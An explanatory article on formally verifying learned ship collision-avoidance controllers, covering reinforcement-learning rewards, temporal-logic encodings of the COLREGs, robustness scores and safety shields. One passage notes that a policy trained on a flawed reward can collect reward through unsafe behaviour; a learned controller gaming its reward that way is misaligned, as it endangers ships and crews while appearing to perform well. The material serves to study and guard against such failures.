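# Formal verification of learned collision-avoidance controllers, with a ship at sea as the main example

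## What would it mean to prove that a learned controller avoids collisions?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets an exactly stated requirement. Industry already relies on computer-aided tools for this, mostly for systems whose rules an engineer wrote down. A learned controller is harder to verify because it contains no line of reasoning that anyone could check. Its behavior depends on the numbers inside a neural network, which a training algorithm adjusts until the network steers well. Even a small network for steering a ship, with two layers of 64 artificial neurons, has roughly 9,000 such numbers.

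Ships are a good main example because researchers have often tried machine learning on them and because the law prescribes how they must avoid each other. Sarhadi, Naeem and Athanasopoulos (2022), in *A Survey of Recent Machine Learning Solutions for Ship Collision Avoidance*, found that reinforcement learning with neural networks dominated recent work on planning a ship's movements.

### One ship approaching another

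Suppose a learned controller is steering a container ship (the "own ship") north at 6 metres per second, about 12 knots. A second ship (the "other ship") is 2,400 metres ahead and 2,400 metres to the right, heading west at the same speed. If neither changes course or speed, both will reach the same point after 400 seconds.

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, built a controller for encounters of this kind. At each ten-second time step, the controller receives an observation of 27 numbers, including the own ship's speed, heading and turning rate, its distance to the goal, and the distance and direction of any ship in each of four sectors around it. The policy, here a neural network, maps the observation to one of 49 actions, nearly all of which pair an acceleration with a turning rate. Both ships then move, and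 the next observation reflects the effect of the last action. The controller and the vehicle thus form a closed loop, each acting on the other over time. In the crossing above, the policy makes forty decisions in this loop before the two tracks meet.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the policy by trial and error. After each step the training program computes a reward, a number that scores what happened. Krasowski and Althoff give +50 for reaching the goal area, −50 for a collision, −40 for coming to a stop and −25 for running out of time, plus smaller terms for progress, speed and conduct towards the other ship. The learning algorithm tries actions, at first more or less at random, and adjusts the network to increase the expected total reward.

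### Why a penalty for collisions gives no guarantee

The collision penalty discourages collisions, but training maximises the average reward, so it can favour a policy that sometimes collides over one that never does. For example, if we count only the large rewards, an imaginary policy that reaches the goal in 99 voyages out of 100 and collides in the remaining one averages 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 50 = 49. A second policy that never collides, but is so cautious that it runs out of time in 5 voyages out of 100, averages only 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 25 = 46.25.

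A larger penalty does not guarantee that the highest-scoring policy avoids collisions. At −5,000 per collision, the first policy's average drops to −0.5, below that of the cautious policy. But a policy that collides once in 2,000 voyages and otherwise reaches the goal would still average about 47.5, more than the cautious one. Training is also not guaranteed to find the best policy for the reward. Krasowski and Althoff note that a reward for following the rules cannot guarantee that the ship follows them, because training only maximises the reward.

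The average also covers only the situations that came up in training. Positions, headings and speeds vary continuously, so any finite number of practice encounters leaves gaps. The network's 9,000 numbers still produce an output in those gaps, but training has not tested it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the pitfalls of putting safety into the reward, because even with a correct reward, trained policies struggle in states unlike those of their training. A hand-written reward may also overlook some detail, and the policy can then collect reward through unsafe behaviour. Learning safety from rewards does have the advantage of not needing an explicit model of the ship or its surroundings, which a guarantee requires, and it may be the better choice where a failure does little damage.

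### Which ship gives way

The requirement comes from the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. According to *COLREG*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization (the United Nations agency for shipping), they contain 41 rules, many of them about lights, shapes and sound signals. A handful govern how two ships in sight of each other must steer.

These rules apply once there is a risk of collision. Under Rule 7, as printed in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, such a risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change. In the example, the other ship stays at 45 degrees off the own ship's bow while the distance shrinks to zero. Planning software usually computes the closest point of approach. Sarhadi and colleagues explain that this is how near two ships would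 come if both held their speed and direction. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to the own ship and **w** is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time t = −(**r** · **w**) / |**w**|², and the distance is then |**r** + t**w**|. With **r** = (2400, 2400) and **w** = (−6, −6), t is 400 seconds and the distance is zero.

Who must act depends on the geometry:

| Encounter | When it arises | Who gives way |
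|---|---|---|
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | One ship comes up on another from behind, more than 22.5 degrees aft of the line straight out from the other's side | The overtaking ship |
| Head-on (Rule 14) | Two power-driven ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both: each turns to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side |
| Crossing (Rule 15) | The courses of two power-driven ships cross | The ship that has the other on her own starboard side; she should avoid crossing ahead |

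The give-way vessel is the ship that must manoeuvre. In the example this is the own ship, because the other ship lies to starboard. Rule 16 requires it to act early and substantially, and Rule 8 calls for a change of course or speed large enough for the other ship to notice. Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting as it should, and it must manoeuvre when the two are so close that the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision. A controller that turned away from every approaching ship would therefore break the rules in about half of crossings, those where its ship is the stand-on vessel. It would also mislead the other ship's crew, who plan their manoeuvre expecting the stand-on vessel to hold its course and speed.

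Sarhadi and colleagues note that these rules are hard to translate into algorithms because the drafters wrote them for human readers. The phrase "in ample time", for example, doesn't specify a number of seconds. Before a proof is possible, someone has to turn such phrases into a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Specifications are usually written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens.

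### The form of every guarantee

The claim to prove is that if the model of the ships and sensors holds, every trajectory satisfies the specification. A trajectory is the position, heading and speed of both ships at each moment. The proof must cover every starting situation and every movement of the other ship that the model allows, as well as every action that the controller might select.

Logicians write M ⊨ P for "the system M satisfies the property P". *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes the common practice of adding a third term, E, a specification of the environment, to make the assumptions explicit. For a control system, E closes the feedback loop by modeling how the controller's outputs affect its later inputs.

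*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a guarantee into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For the ship, the world model consists of equations for how the own ship responds to an action, limits on what the other ship can do, and assumptions about sensors. Krasowski and Althoff assume, for instance, that the own ship's instruments measure the other ship's state without error. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the controller meets the specification, given the world model. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a verifier outputs either yes, sometimes with a proof that others can check, or no, typically with a counterexample, which is a specific run in which the system violates the property.

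The verifier is the most mathematical of these parts and probably the least worrying. If the radar misplaces the other ship by 300 metres, the theorem remains true, but the ship may still collide because one of the theorem's assumptions is false. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) concedes that a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment may be difficult or even impossible to provide. Learning the model from data does not solve this problem. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, Yu (2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors in observations or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. A model need not be detailed, though. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues accept one much simpler than the real system, provided that it covers all the safety-relevant behaviour the real system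 might show.

The specification can also be weaker than a reader expects, because proving that the ship always obeys the formalised rules does not prove that it never collides. No controller can prevent every collision if the other ship is fast and determined to ram. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues observe that researchers therefore often prove legal safety, which does not count a collision as a violation if others made it inevitable.

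### How a proof can cover infinitely many trajectories

No computer can simulate every possible movement of the other ship one at a time, so verification usually computes with sets. The reachable set contains every state a system can reach within a given time under the stated assumptions. Krasowski and Althoff assume in one of their predictions that the other ship never accelerates by more than 0.045 metres per second squared, in any direction, and never exceeds 10 metres per second. If the ship is moving at 6 metres per second and holds its course and speed, it will be 360 metres further on after 60 seconds. Acceleration can shift it from that point by at most ½ × 0.045 × 60² = 81 metres. Its possible positions therefore form a disc of that radius, to which the program must add the dimensions of the hull. After 180 seconds, the same formula gives a radius of 729 metres.

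That later disc is too big, because the other ship would have to exceed 14 metres per second to reach its far edge, which the speed limit forbids. The disc is an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. Over-approximations are often far easier to compute than the exact set, and they err on the safe side. If the own ship's planned track stays clear of the discs at every moment, not only at sample times, no collision can occur within those 180 seconds, whatever the other ship does within its limits. If the track touches a disc, there may be a real danger, or the track may only cross a part of the disc that the other ship could never reach.

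A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it proves safety whenever the system is safe. The check with discs is sound but incomplete because, relative to the model, it accepts no harmful actions and rejects some harmless ones. Collision avoidance requires soundness. Incompleteness reduces performance, and a crude enough check will reject every action the ship could take.

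Testing looks for failures rather than proving their absence. In safety validation, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe it, engineers typically do this by running simulations, and a failure is any violation of the specification. One failing run shows that the system is unsafe in the simulated world, but a thousand clean runs support only a statistical estimate and cannot guarantee that the next will be clean. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete a clean million about 37 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent confidence would take about three million clean miles. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues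 point out that people may start to drive more aggressively around such cars as they get used to them. A trial at sea does, however, test the controller in real waves and with real radar, whereas a proof relies on descriptions of them.

### Three different things to prove

"The controller is verified" can mean at least three things, and the difference matters more than the shared word suggests.

A guard makes it possible to prove that each action the ship executes is safe, without analyzing the network. The guard is a checked component that restricts or corrects the learned policy's actions. The check has to extend beyond the next ten seconds, because a ship that has not yet collided may already be too close to turn away. In the scheme of Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, an action passes only if every state it can lead to is safe and leaves at least one further action that passes. A ship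 that starts in such a state can therefore stay safe until the end of the period the check covers.

One can instead prove a property of the network's outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys sound methods for this. For the ship, the property might be that the network never selects a turn to port when the observation includes a crossing ship to starboard at less than 3,000 metres. The proof covers infinitely many observations, but only a single decision for each. A network with this property can still turn to starboard too late, or by too little, and collide.

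One can instead prove that the closed loop stays safe, meaning that the network and the ship together never reach a collision from any starting state in a given set. This is closest to what a passenger would mean by a safe controller, and it requires the verifier to follow the network and ship through every step of the encounter. A guard that checks far enough ahead can provide the same guarantee for the guarded ship. That guarantee does not extend to the network alone, which may have learned to propose collision courses that the guard rejects.

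## How are the rules for avoiding collisions at sea turned into formulas a computer can check?

A proof about the guard, the network or the closed loop needs a specification with exact numbers. Before a program can check whether a ship has given way under Rule 15, someone has to decide how close the ships must be for the duty to begin, how large a turn fulfils it, and how soon the ship must turn.

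Krasowski and Althoff made these decisions in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021) for power-driven ships on the open sea, assuming deep water and good visibility. To their knowledge, they were the first to write the COLREGs in temporal logic, although *Formal verification of COLREG-Based Navigation of maritime autonomous systems* (Shokri-Manninen, Vain and Waldén, 2020) had already applied formal verification to navigation under these rules. Krasowski and Althoff revised their formulas in 2024 for the learned controller that steers the container ship.

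### Always, eventually and until

The formulas consist of predicates and operators. A predicate is a statement about the ships at one moment, such as "the other ship is to starboard", and it is either true or false. The usual logical signs connect predicates: ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and A ⟹ B means "if A, then B". Temporal operators extend a statement over the time steps of a trajectory, which here are ten seconds apart:

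- G φ ("always") is true if φ holds at every time step from now on.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ holds at one or more of those time steps.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if φ holds at every time step until ψ does.

Krasowski and Althoff use metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to these operators. F₀₋₁₃₀ φ means that φ holds at some moment within the next 130 seconds, and G₁₀₋₆₀ φ means that it holds at every step between 10 and 60 seconds from now. Operators can be nested, as in G(alarm ⟹ F₀₋₃₀ answer), which means that whenever an alarm sounds, an answer follows within 30 seconds. Without the G, the formula would cover only an alarm at the first time step.

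### Testing for a collision course

The duties to give way and to stand on arise only when two ships are on a collision course, so the formulas need a test for a collision course. Krasowski and Althoff use the velocity obstacle, a geometric construction from robotics. They draw a circle around each ship, then shrink the own ship to a point and add its circle's radius to that of the other ship's circle. The two lines from this point that just touch the enlarged circle form the sides of a cone. If both ships hold their course and speed, the original circles will meet if the own ship's velocity relative to the other ship points into this cone. The cone extends arcsin(R/d) to either side of the line from the own ship to the other ship, where R is the enlarged radius and d is the distance between the ships.

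A ship need not manoeuvre now to avoid a collision two hours away, so the test also has a time limit. It counts only encounters in which the relative speed is at least d divided by 420 seconds, where d is the distance between the ships, which means they could cover that distance within seven minutes. The 2024 version by Krasowski and Althoff adds two safety margins. The circle around the other ship has a radius of three ship lengths, and the test considers speeds for the controlled ship up to 1 metre per second above and below its current speed.

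This test is equivalent to a limit on the distance at the closest point of approach, because the relative velocity points into the cone exactly when the closest approach is still to come and will be less than R. Choosing the radius has much the same effect as setting a threshold for a dangerous distance, although Krasowski and Althoff count the lack of a separate threshold as an advantage of the velocity obstacle.

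Turning the rules into formulas can introduce mistakes. The 2021 paper prints the time condition with the inequality sign reversed, which contradicts its own explanation. As printed, the formula would ignore all urgent encounters. The 2024 version has the correct sign. A verifier could not have found this error, because it takes the specification as given.

### The crossing rule

The predicate *crossing* is true if the ships are on a collision course, the other ship lies between 5 and 112.5 degrees to starboard of the own ship's bow, and the other ship's heading points towards the own ship's left. The 112.5-degree limit (90 + 22.5) is the border of the overtaking sector in Rule 13.

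A crossing that lasts only a few seconds should not oblige anyone to turn. Krasowski and Althoff therefore define a *persistent crossing*:

persistent crossing = ¬crossing ∧ G₁₀₋₆₀ (crossing)

The condition is true when the ships are not yet in a crossing at this time step but will be in one from the next step until at least 60 seconds from now. To predict this, the program assumes that both ships keep their course and speed. The 60 seconds are the "reaction time", which represents how long a human officer would need to decide whether the encounter will last. Because of the ¬crossing, the condition is true only just before the crossing begins, and the deadlines run from that moment.

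The rule for the give-way vessel, which Krasowski and Althoff label R3, is then:

G( persistent crossing ⟹ F₀₋₁₃₀ (starboard turn) ∧ F₆₀₋₂₀₀ (¬collision course) )

*Starboard turn* is true once the own ship has changed its heading to the right by at least 20 degrees since the crossing began. The formula requires that whenever a lasting crossing begins, the own ship must make a clear turn to starboard within 130 seconds, and the ships must be off their collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the start. The deadlines combine a reaction time of 60 seconds with a manoeuvre time of 70 seconds, since 60 + 70 = 130 and 60 + 2 × 70 = 200.

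Both requirements are needed because a visible turn may still be too small to avoid the other ship, and a ship can leave the collision course by a manoeuvre that the other crew does not notice. Rule 8 of the COLREGs allows a change of course or speed, but R3 is stricter and does not allow a ship to give way only by slowing down.

### An example with times and headings

This example uses the same crossing of two ships at 6 metres per second but starts 25 seconds earlier, when the other ship is 2,550 metres ahead and 2,550 metres to the right. Both ships are 175 metres long and the own ship's circle has a radius of one ship length, so the enlarged radius R is 175 + 3 × 175 = 700 metres. The own ship holds its course for 70 seconds, turns to starboard at one degree per second for 40 seconds, and then stays on its new heading.

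| Time | Own heading | Predicted closest approach | Collision course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0° | 0 m, in 425 s | No, because it is more than 420 s away |
| 10 s | 0° | 0 m, in 415 s | Yes |
| 60 s | 0° | 0 m, in 365 s | Yes |
| 90 s | 20° | about 510 m | Yes, because it is below 700 m |
| 110 s | 40° | about 965 m | No |

There is no crossing at time 0, but the prediction contains one at every step from 10 to 60 seconds, so the persistent-crossing condition is true and both requirements apply. The own ship has turned by 20 degrees after 90 seconds, before the deadline of 130 seconds. The collision course has ended by 110 seconds, within the window of 60 to 200 seconds, so R3 holds at time 0. No new crossing begins at the later steps, so the condition is false there and the implication holds without any further manoeuvre.

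If the own ship had stopped turning at 20 degrees, it would have satisfied the first requirement but broken the second. The predicted closest approach would have remained at about 510 metres, and the ships would still have been on a collision course after 200 seconds. If it had started the full 40-degree turn only at 120 seconds, it would have passed the other ship at about 820 metres, a safe distance by this test, but it would still have violated R3 because it would have turned by only 10 degrees after 130 seconds.

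### The six rules and their order

Krasowski and Althoff number their rules R1 to R6. The numbers are their own and differ from those of the COLREGs.

| Formal rule | Content | COLREGs |
|---|---|---|
| R1, emergency | G( emergency ⟹ (emergency manoeuvre U emergency over) ) | The last-minute manoeuvre in Rule 17 |
| R2, safe speed | G( 0 ≤ speed ≤ maximum speed ) | Rule 6 |
| R3, crossing | A starboard turn and an end to the collision course | Rules 15 and 16 |
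| R4, head-on | The same as R3, for ships on nearly opposite courses | Rules 14 and 16 |
| R5, overtaking | The same, but the turn may go to either side | Rules 13 and 16 |
| R6, stand-on | G( stand-on ⟹ (no turn U ¬stand-on) ) | Rule 17 |

An emergency exists if the own ship, keeping its course and speed, would touch the other ship's reachable set within the next 180 seconds. The emergency is over when the other ship is behind the own ship, moving away and more than two ship lengths off. In the example, R1 never applies. R2 always holds because the model of the own ship does not allow any other speed, and Krasowski and Althoff leave R2 out of the final set of rules. In R6, "no turn" means a heading change of less than 10 degrees. The formula does not include speed, although Rule 17 requires the stand-on vessel to keep both its course and its speed.

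These rules can conflict, so they need an order of priority. R1 comes first, followed by R3 to R5, which rank equally. Krasowski and Althoff put R6, the stand-on rule, last because the other ship may change course and make the own ship the give-way vessel. Once one of R3 to R5 applies, the other two cannot apply until the collision course has ended. A statechart (a diagram of operating modes and the conditions for switching between them) enforces this order in the controller.

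Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, object that this order may breach Rule 13(d). That rule requires an overtaking ship to keep clear until it is finally past, even if the bearing between the two ships changes. Suppose another ship overtakes the own ship on the starboard side and then turns left across its bow. The formal predicates use only the present positions, headings and speeds, so they can reclassify the encounter as a crossing and require the own ship to give way, although under the COLREGs that duty stays with the ship that began to overtake. Revised formulas could fix this, because temporal logic can express "keep clear until past" as an until-formula.

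### By how much a ship satisfies a rule

A verdict of true or false hides the difference between a ship that meets a deadline easily and one that barely meets it. The robustness value is a number that expresses this difference. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it, and its size gives the margin. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, use the standard definition, which builds the number up from the parts of the formula:

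- For a basic predicate, it is the distance from the threshold. A ship that has turned by 40 degrees when 20 are necessary has a value of +20.
- "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest value over all time steps in its interval, and F takes the largest.
- For φ U ψ, the program considers each moment at which ψ could take over. It takes the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value before it, and then picks the moment with the best result.

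In the example, the largest turn within 130 seconds is 40 degrees, so the first requirement of R3 has a robustness of 40 − 20 = +20 degrees. For the ship that starts to turn at 120 seconds, the robustness is 10 − 20 = −10 degrees.

If we measure the second requirement by the closest approach, its margin is 965 − 700 = 265 metres, and we cannot take the smaller of 20 degrees and 265 metres because the units differ. Müller and colleagues convert everything into seconds by dividing angles by the maximum turning rate, distances by the maximum speed, and differences in speed by the maximum acceleration. At a maximum turning rate of 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) per second, a margin of 20 degrees becomes about 12 seconds, roughly the time the ship would need to use up the margin.

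An engineer can also look for failures by having a search program vary the encounter and check the robustness value, keeping the changes that lower it.

### Satisfying a rule because it never applied

A ship that crosses an empty ocean satisfies R3, the crossing rule, because the formula A ⟹ B means the same as ¬A ∨ B and so is true whenever A is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It is logically correct, since a ship that meets no other ship has not broken the rule, but counting such voyages as compliant can make a compliance rate almost meaningless.

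Müller and colleagues trained a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and ran it in 10,000 random encounters between two ships. It complied with the give-way rules in 95.7 per cent of all encounters, but in only 78.3 per cent of those where a give-way duty arose. Such duties arose in 21.0 per cent of encounters. These figures are averages over ten training runs.

The robustness value has the same weakness. For an implication, it is the larger of two numbers, the margin by which the condition is false and the margin by which the duty is fulfilled, and a reader cannot tell which one it is. Müller and colleagues therefore compute the two separately. The first measures how far the ships were from an encounter that triggers the rule, and the second measures how well the own ship behaved once it had a duty.

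### Comparing the formulas with real ships

If experienced crews regularly violated the formulas, the formulas would probably be wrong. Krasowski and Althoff checked this in 2021 with recordings from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system by which ships broadcast their position, course and speed. The recordings were from January 2019 and covered three sea areas off the US coast, with about 1,300 ships in encounters of two to four vessels. Compliance with each rule was between 98 and 100 per cent, and on average 98 per cent of the ships obeyed all the rules.

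This result shows that the formulas do not classify normal traffic as breaking the rules. It is weaker evidence that they correctly describe what a ship must do in an encounter, because the 98 per cent include every ship that never had a duty. When Krasowski and Althoff later searched a month of traffic in the same areas for critical encounters, they found 49. The formula also counts a ship that acted early as never having had a duty. If a recorded ship turned 30 seconds after the crossing began and was off the collision course before the minute was up, the crossing did not last long enough for R3 to apply, whichever way the ship had turned.

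The check also cannot determine which numbers to use. Krasowski and Althoff chose them based on the COLREGs and expert knowledge. With a limit of 420 seconds, two ships that cross at right angles at 15 knots come under the rule when they are about 4,500 metres apart. Krasowski and Althoff concede that this limit may be too cautious near a coast.

### Acceptance criteria for tests

In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022), Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues formalised the COLREGs to grade simulations. They wrote requirements in signal temporal logic, whose predicates compare measured quantities such as distance or speed with a threshold. A program can then evaluate each simulated voyage without a human judge.

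Pedersen and colleagues, who work at DNV, a company that classifies ships, extended this approach with formulas for Rules 2, 6, 8 and 13 to 17, each with a score between −1 and 1. Some of these formulas follow the legal text more closely than R1 to R6. Krasowski and Althoff treat any speed up to the maximum as safe on the open sea, while Pedersen and colleagues lower the permitted speed in poor visibility, in dense traffic and close to the shore.

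They also treat small course changes differently. Rule 8 discourages a succession of small alterations, because another crew can easily miss them. R3 adds up all the turning since the crossing began, so ten turns of 2 degrees would satisfy it if they fell within the deadline. Pedersen and colleagues count only the first change in such a series, so a ship that avoids the other through many small turns fails their check.

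Their main interest is Rule 17, under which the stand-on vessel first must hold its course, then may act, and finally must act. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained when the rule was new that it allowed the stand-on vessel to act somewhat earlier than before. R6 omits the stage in which the stand-on vessel may act but doesn't have to, so the vessel holds its course until the encounter changes or an emergency begins. Pedersen and colleagues propose limits based on the time left until the closest approach. The stand-on vessel must hold its course until 7 minutes are left, may manoeuvre after that, and must manoeuvre once 5 minutes are left. The other ship should never come within 2 minutes. They offer these numbers as examples, and their formula tests only the 7-minute and 2-minute limits.

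In the example crossing, R3 first detects the collision course 420 seconds, or exactly 7 minutes, before the predicted collision. Under these limits, the stand-on ship would therefore be free to manoeuvre as soon as the give-way ship's duty begins. If the give-way ship used all the time that R3 allows, it would complete its 20-degree turn 295 seconds before the predicted collision, 5 seconds after the stand-on ship had become obliged to act. Each set of numbers is plausible by itself, but if each ship followed a different set, both could end up manoeuvring at the same time. Rule 17 avoids fixed times by making the stand-on vessel's freedom to act depend on what the other ship is visibly doing.

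### What resists formalisation

Some of the vague terms can be made precise just by choosing a number. For example, the COLREGs do not specify the width of the sector ahead in which two ships count as meeting head-on. Researchers usually choose 5 or 10 degrees to either side, and the choice can reverse a ship's duty. Suppose the other ship is 7 degrees to port, on a course 8 degrees off the exact opposite of the own ship's. With a limit of 5 degrees, this is a crossing and the own ship must hold its course, but with a limit of 10 degrees, it is a head-on encounter and the own ship must turn to starboard. An authority could settle this by choosing one of the two limits.

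"Readily apparent" in Rule 8 is harder to formalize because it depends on who is watching and how. The rule covers observers watching by eye or by radar. Krasowski and Althoff use the same threshold of 20 degrees day and night and for ships of every size. Pedersen and colleagues suggest a smaller threshold in narrow channels and say that their parameters may vary with the type of ship and the location. They plan to study recorded traffic and accidents and interview experienced navigators to find better values.

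Good seamanship is even harder to formalise. Rule 8 requires due regard for it. Rule 2, in IMO's 2026 edition, holds a ship and her crew responsible for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by special circumstances. It also recognises that special circumstances may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A formula can contain only the exceptions its author thought of, so it cannot cover the unlisted ones that Rule 2 exists for. Pedersen and colleagues formalise Rule 2 by drawing a region around each ship and requiring that the regions never overlap. This captures the purpose of avoiding a collision but leaves out the duty of precaution, so a controller could satisfy every formula and still break Rule 2.

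R1 has the same problem. Krasowski and Althoff treat the emergency manoeuvre as one that minimises the risk of collision, but the COLREGs do not define what that means. Krasowski and Althoff therefore do not specify this requirement formally or verify that their manoeuvre meets it. A proof that covers R1 shows that the ship starts its emergency manoeuvre at the right moment and continues until the emergency is over. It does not show that the manoeuvre is a good one, which is left to design and testing.

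### Rules that no ship can satisfy

A set of formulas may also contradict itself, in which case no controller can satisfy it. Krasowski and Althoff say that the COLREGs can always be satisfied when two ships meet, but they have not proved that the same is true of their formulas. Whether it is depends on the parameters, which they tuned by hand. If the program detected a crossing too late, for instance, an emergency could begin in the middle of a correct give-way manoeuvre. They suggest that a theorem prover might show that the chosen parameters are compatible, but expect this to be difficult because positions and speeds vary continuously.

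With three ships, the rules themselves can conflict. If one ship is overtaking the own ship while another approaches on a collision course from starboard, the own ship must hold its course for the first and turn for the second. Müller and colleagues remark that such situations are easy to construct, so they restrict their encounters to two ships.

A human officer would use the freedom that Rule 2 gives to resolve a conflict between duties. Pedersen and colleagues simulated such a conflict, in which the own ship met one vessel head-on and was the stand-on vessel for another that crossed its path. A turn to starboard scored well for the head-on encounter but received −1.0 under Rule 17 for the crossing. In a second run, the own ship sailed a full circle before turning to starboard. All its scores were positive, including 1.00 under Rule 17, even though a full circle is hard to reconcile with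 a duty to keep course and speed. An engineer can use such scores to help compare manoeuvres, but not to determine which duty the law puts first.

When a ship's duties to two other ships conflict, the order of priority must be settled before anything can be proved. A programmer could rank the duties, but the ranking would not be part of the COLREGs, and the crews of the other two ships would not know of it. Krasowski and Althoff therefore limit their guarantee to encounters between two ships, and argue that regulators must fill this gap in the rules before autonomous ships can enter commercial service.

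## How can a guard keep a learning algorithm from choosing an unsafe action?

Once the specification is exact, a guard can check each action against it before the ship acts. This matters most during training, when the learning algorithm tries actions at random and changes the network with every update. A proof about the guard remains valid however the network changes, but Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that the network itself would have to be verified again after each update.

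### Looking more than one step ahead

Suppose a ship moves along a line of cells towards a rock. Its state is its distance d from the rock and its speed, which is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step the controller may raise or lower the speed by 1 or keep it the same, and the ship then moves forward at the new speed. It crashes if d falls to 0 or below.

If the ship is at d = 3 with speed 2 and keeps its speed, it moves to d = 1. A guard that checks only the next position would accept this action, because the ship has not crashed at d = 1. But the ship can then slow only to speed 1, which takes it to d = 0, so the crash became certain when it kept its speed at d = 3.

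A program can find such traps by working backwards from the crash. It starts with all states in which d is at least 1 and removes those from which every available action leads to a crash. Here that removes a single state, d = 1 at speed 2. The program then looks for states from which every action leads to a crash or to a removed state. There are none, because even at d = 3 and speed 2 the ship can slow to 1 and reach d = 2, so the program stops. The guard forbids every action that ends in a crash or in the removed state, which leaves these new speeds:

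| Distance | Allowed from speed 0 | Allowed from speed 1 | Allowed from speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 0 | 0 | none, a crash is certain |
| d = 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| d = 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| d = 4 or more | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

A one-step check would have allowed two more moves, both at d = 3: keeping speed 2, and accelerating from 1 to 2.

### A game against the environment

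Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied this kind of backward computation to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018). A shield is a guard that a program computes in advance from a model and a temporal-logic specification. The researchers took the idea from 2015 research on control software that does not learn.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe the computation as a game between the controller and the environment, which stands for everything the controller does not decide, such as currents and other ships. The controller wins if the system never enters an unsafe state. The word "game" means only that the shield must work for every behaviour of the environment that the model allows, however unlikely. If S₀ is the set of states that are safe at present, the program repeatedly computes

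Sₖ₊₁ = { s in Sₖ : some action leads only to states in Sₖ, whatever the environment does }

until the set stops shrinking. The states that remain form the winning region, and all others are losing.

Unlike the rock, a current would have moves to make. Suppose it can, at any step, carry a moving ship one cell further than its speed. Then d = 2 at speed 2 is also a losing state, because a ship that slows to 1 could still travel two cells. The ship may now keep speed 2 only if d is at least 6, compared with 4 in still water. The shield requires this extra distance even if the current rarely flows.

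A specification can also require the shield to store information about past events. In one example by Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. At up to 2 litres per second, an open valve can add 6 litres before the controller may close it again, so the shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, because each state records the time since the last switch as well as the water level. A shield for the crossing rule R3 would have to count the thirteen time steps up to the 130-second deadline and store the heading at which the crossing began.

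Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if the environment, behaving as modelled, could then cause a violation. In the game, the controller wins if the environment departs from the model, so the guarantee no longer holds once the real current is stronger than the modelled one. A guard for a car's cruise control that Fulton and Platzer published in 2018 partly addresses this problem. According to Krasowski and colleagues, it has a monitor that compares observed movements with the model, which can reveal that the model is wrong.

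### Why a safe action must always exist

The winning region is an invariant set, meaning that from any state in it, some available control can keep the system inside it forever. Without such a set, a guard may keep rejecting dangerous actions until no safe action is left.

Sometimes no invariant set exists. If the current can also carry a stopped ship towards the rock, every state in the example is losing, because the ship has no reverse gear. The backward computation then removes every state, and the engineer learns that no guard can solve the problem as modelled. Simpler guards can hide this. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a list of if/else rules can replace a rejected action only with a default one, and a safe default does not always exist. A general-purpose constraint solver can search for a safe alternative,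 but it cannot guarantee in advance that one exists.

When the full invariant set is too hard to compute, the guard can instead use a fallback manoeuvre, which is a prepared sequence of actions that brings the system to a state where it can remain safely. The guard accepts a proposed action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. If no proposed action passes at the next step, the controller carries out the fallback that the guard has already verified.

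For the ship and the rock, the fallback is to slow by 1 at each step until the ship stops. This gives the same table as the backward computation. A fallback guard is generally stricter, because it rejects any state from which its one prepared manoeuvre would fail, even if another would succeed. For example, a ship that can no longer stop in time might still be able to avoid the rock by turning.

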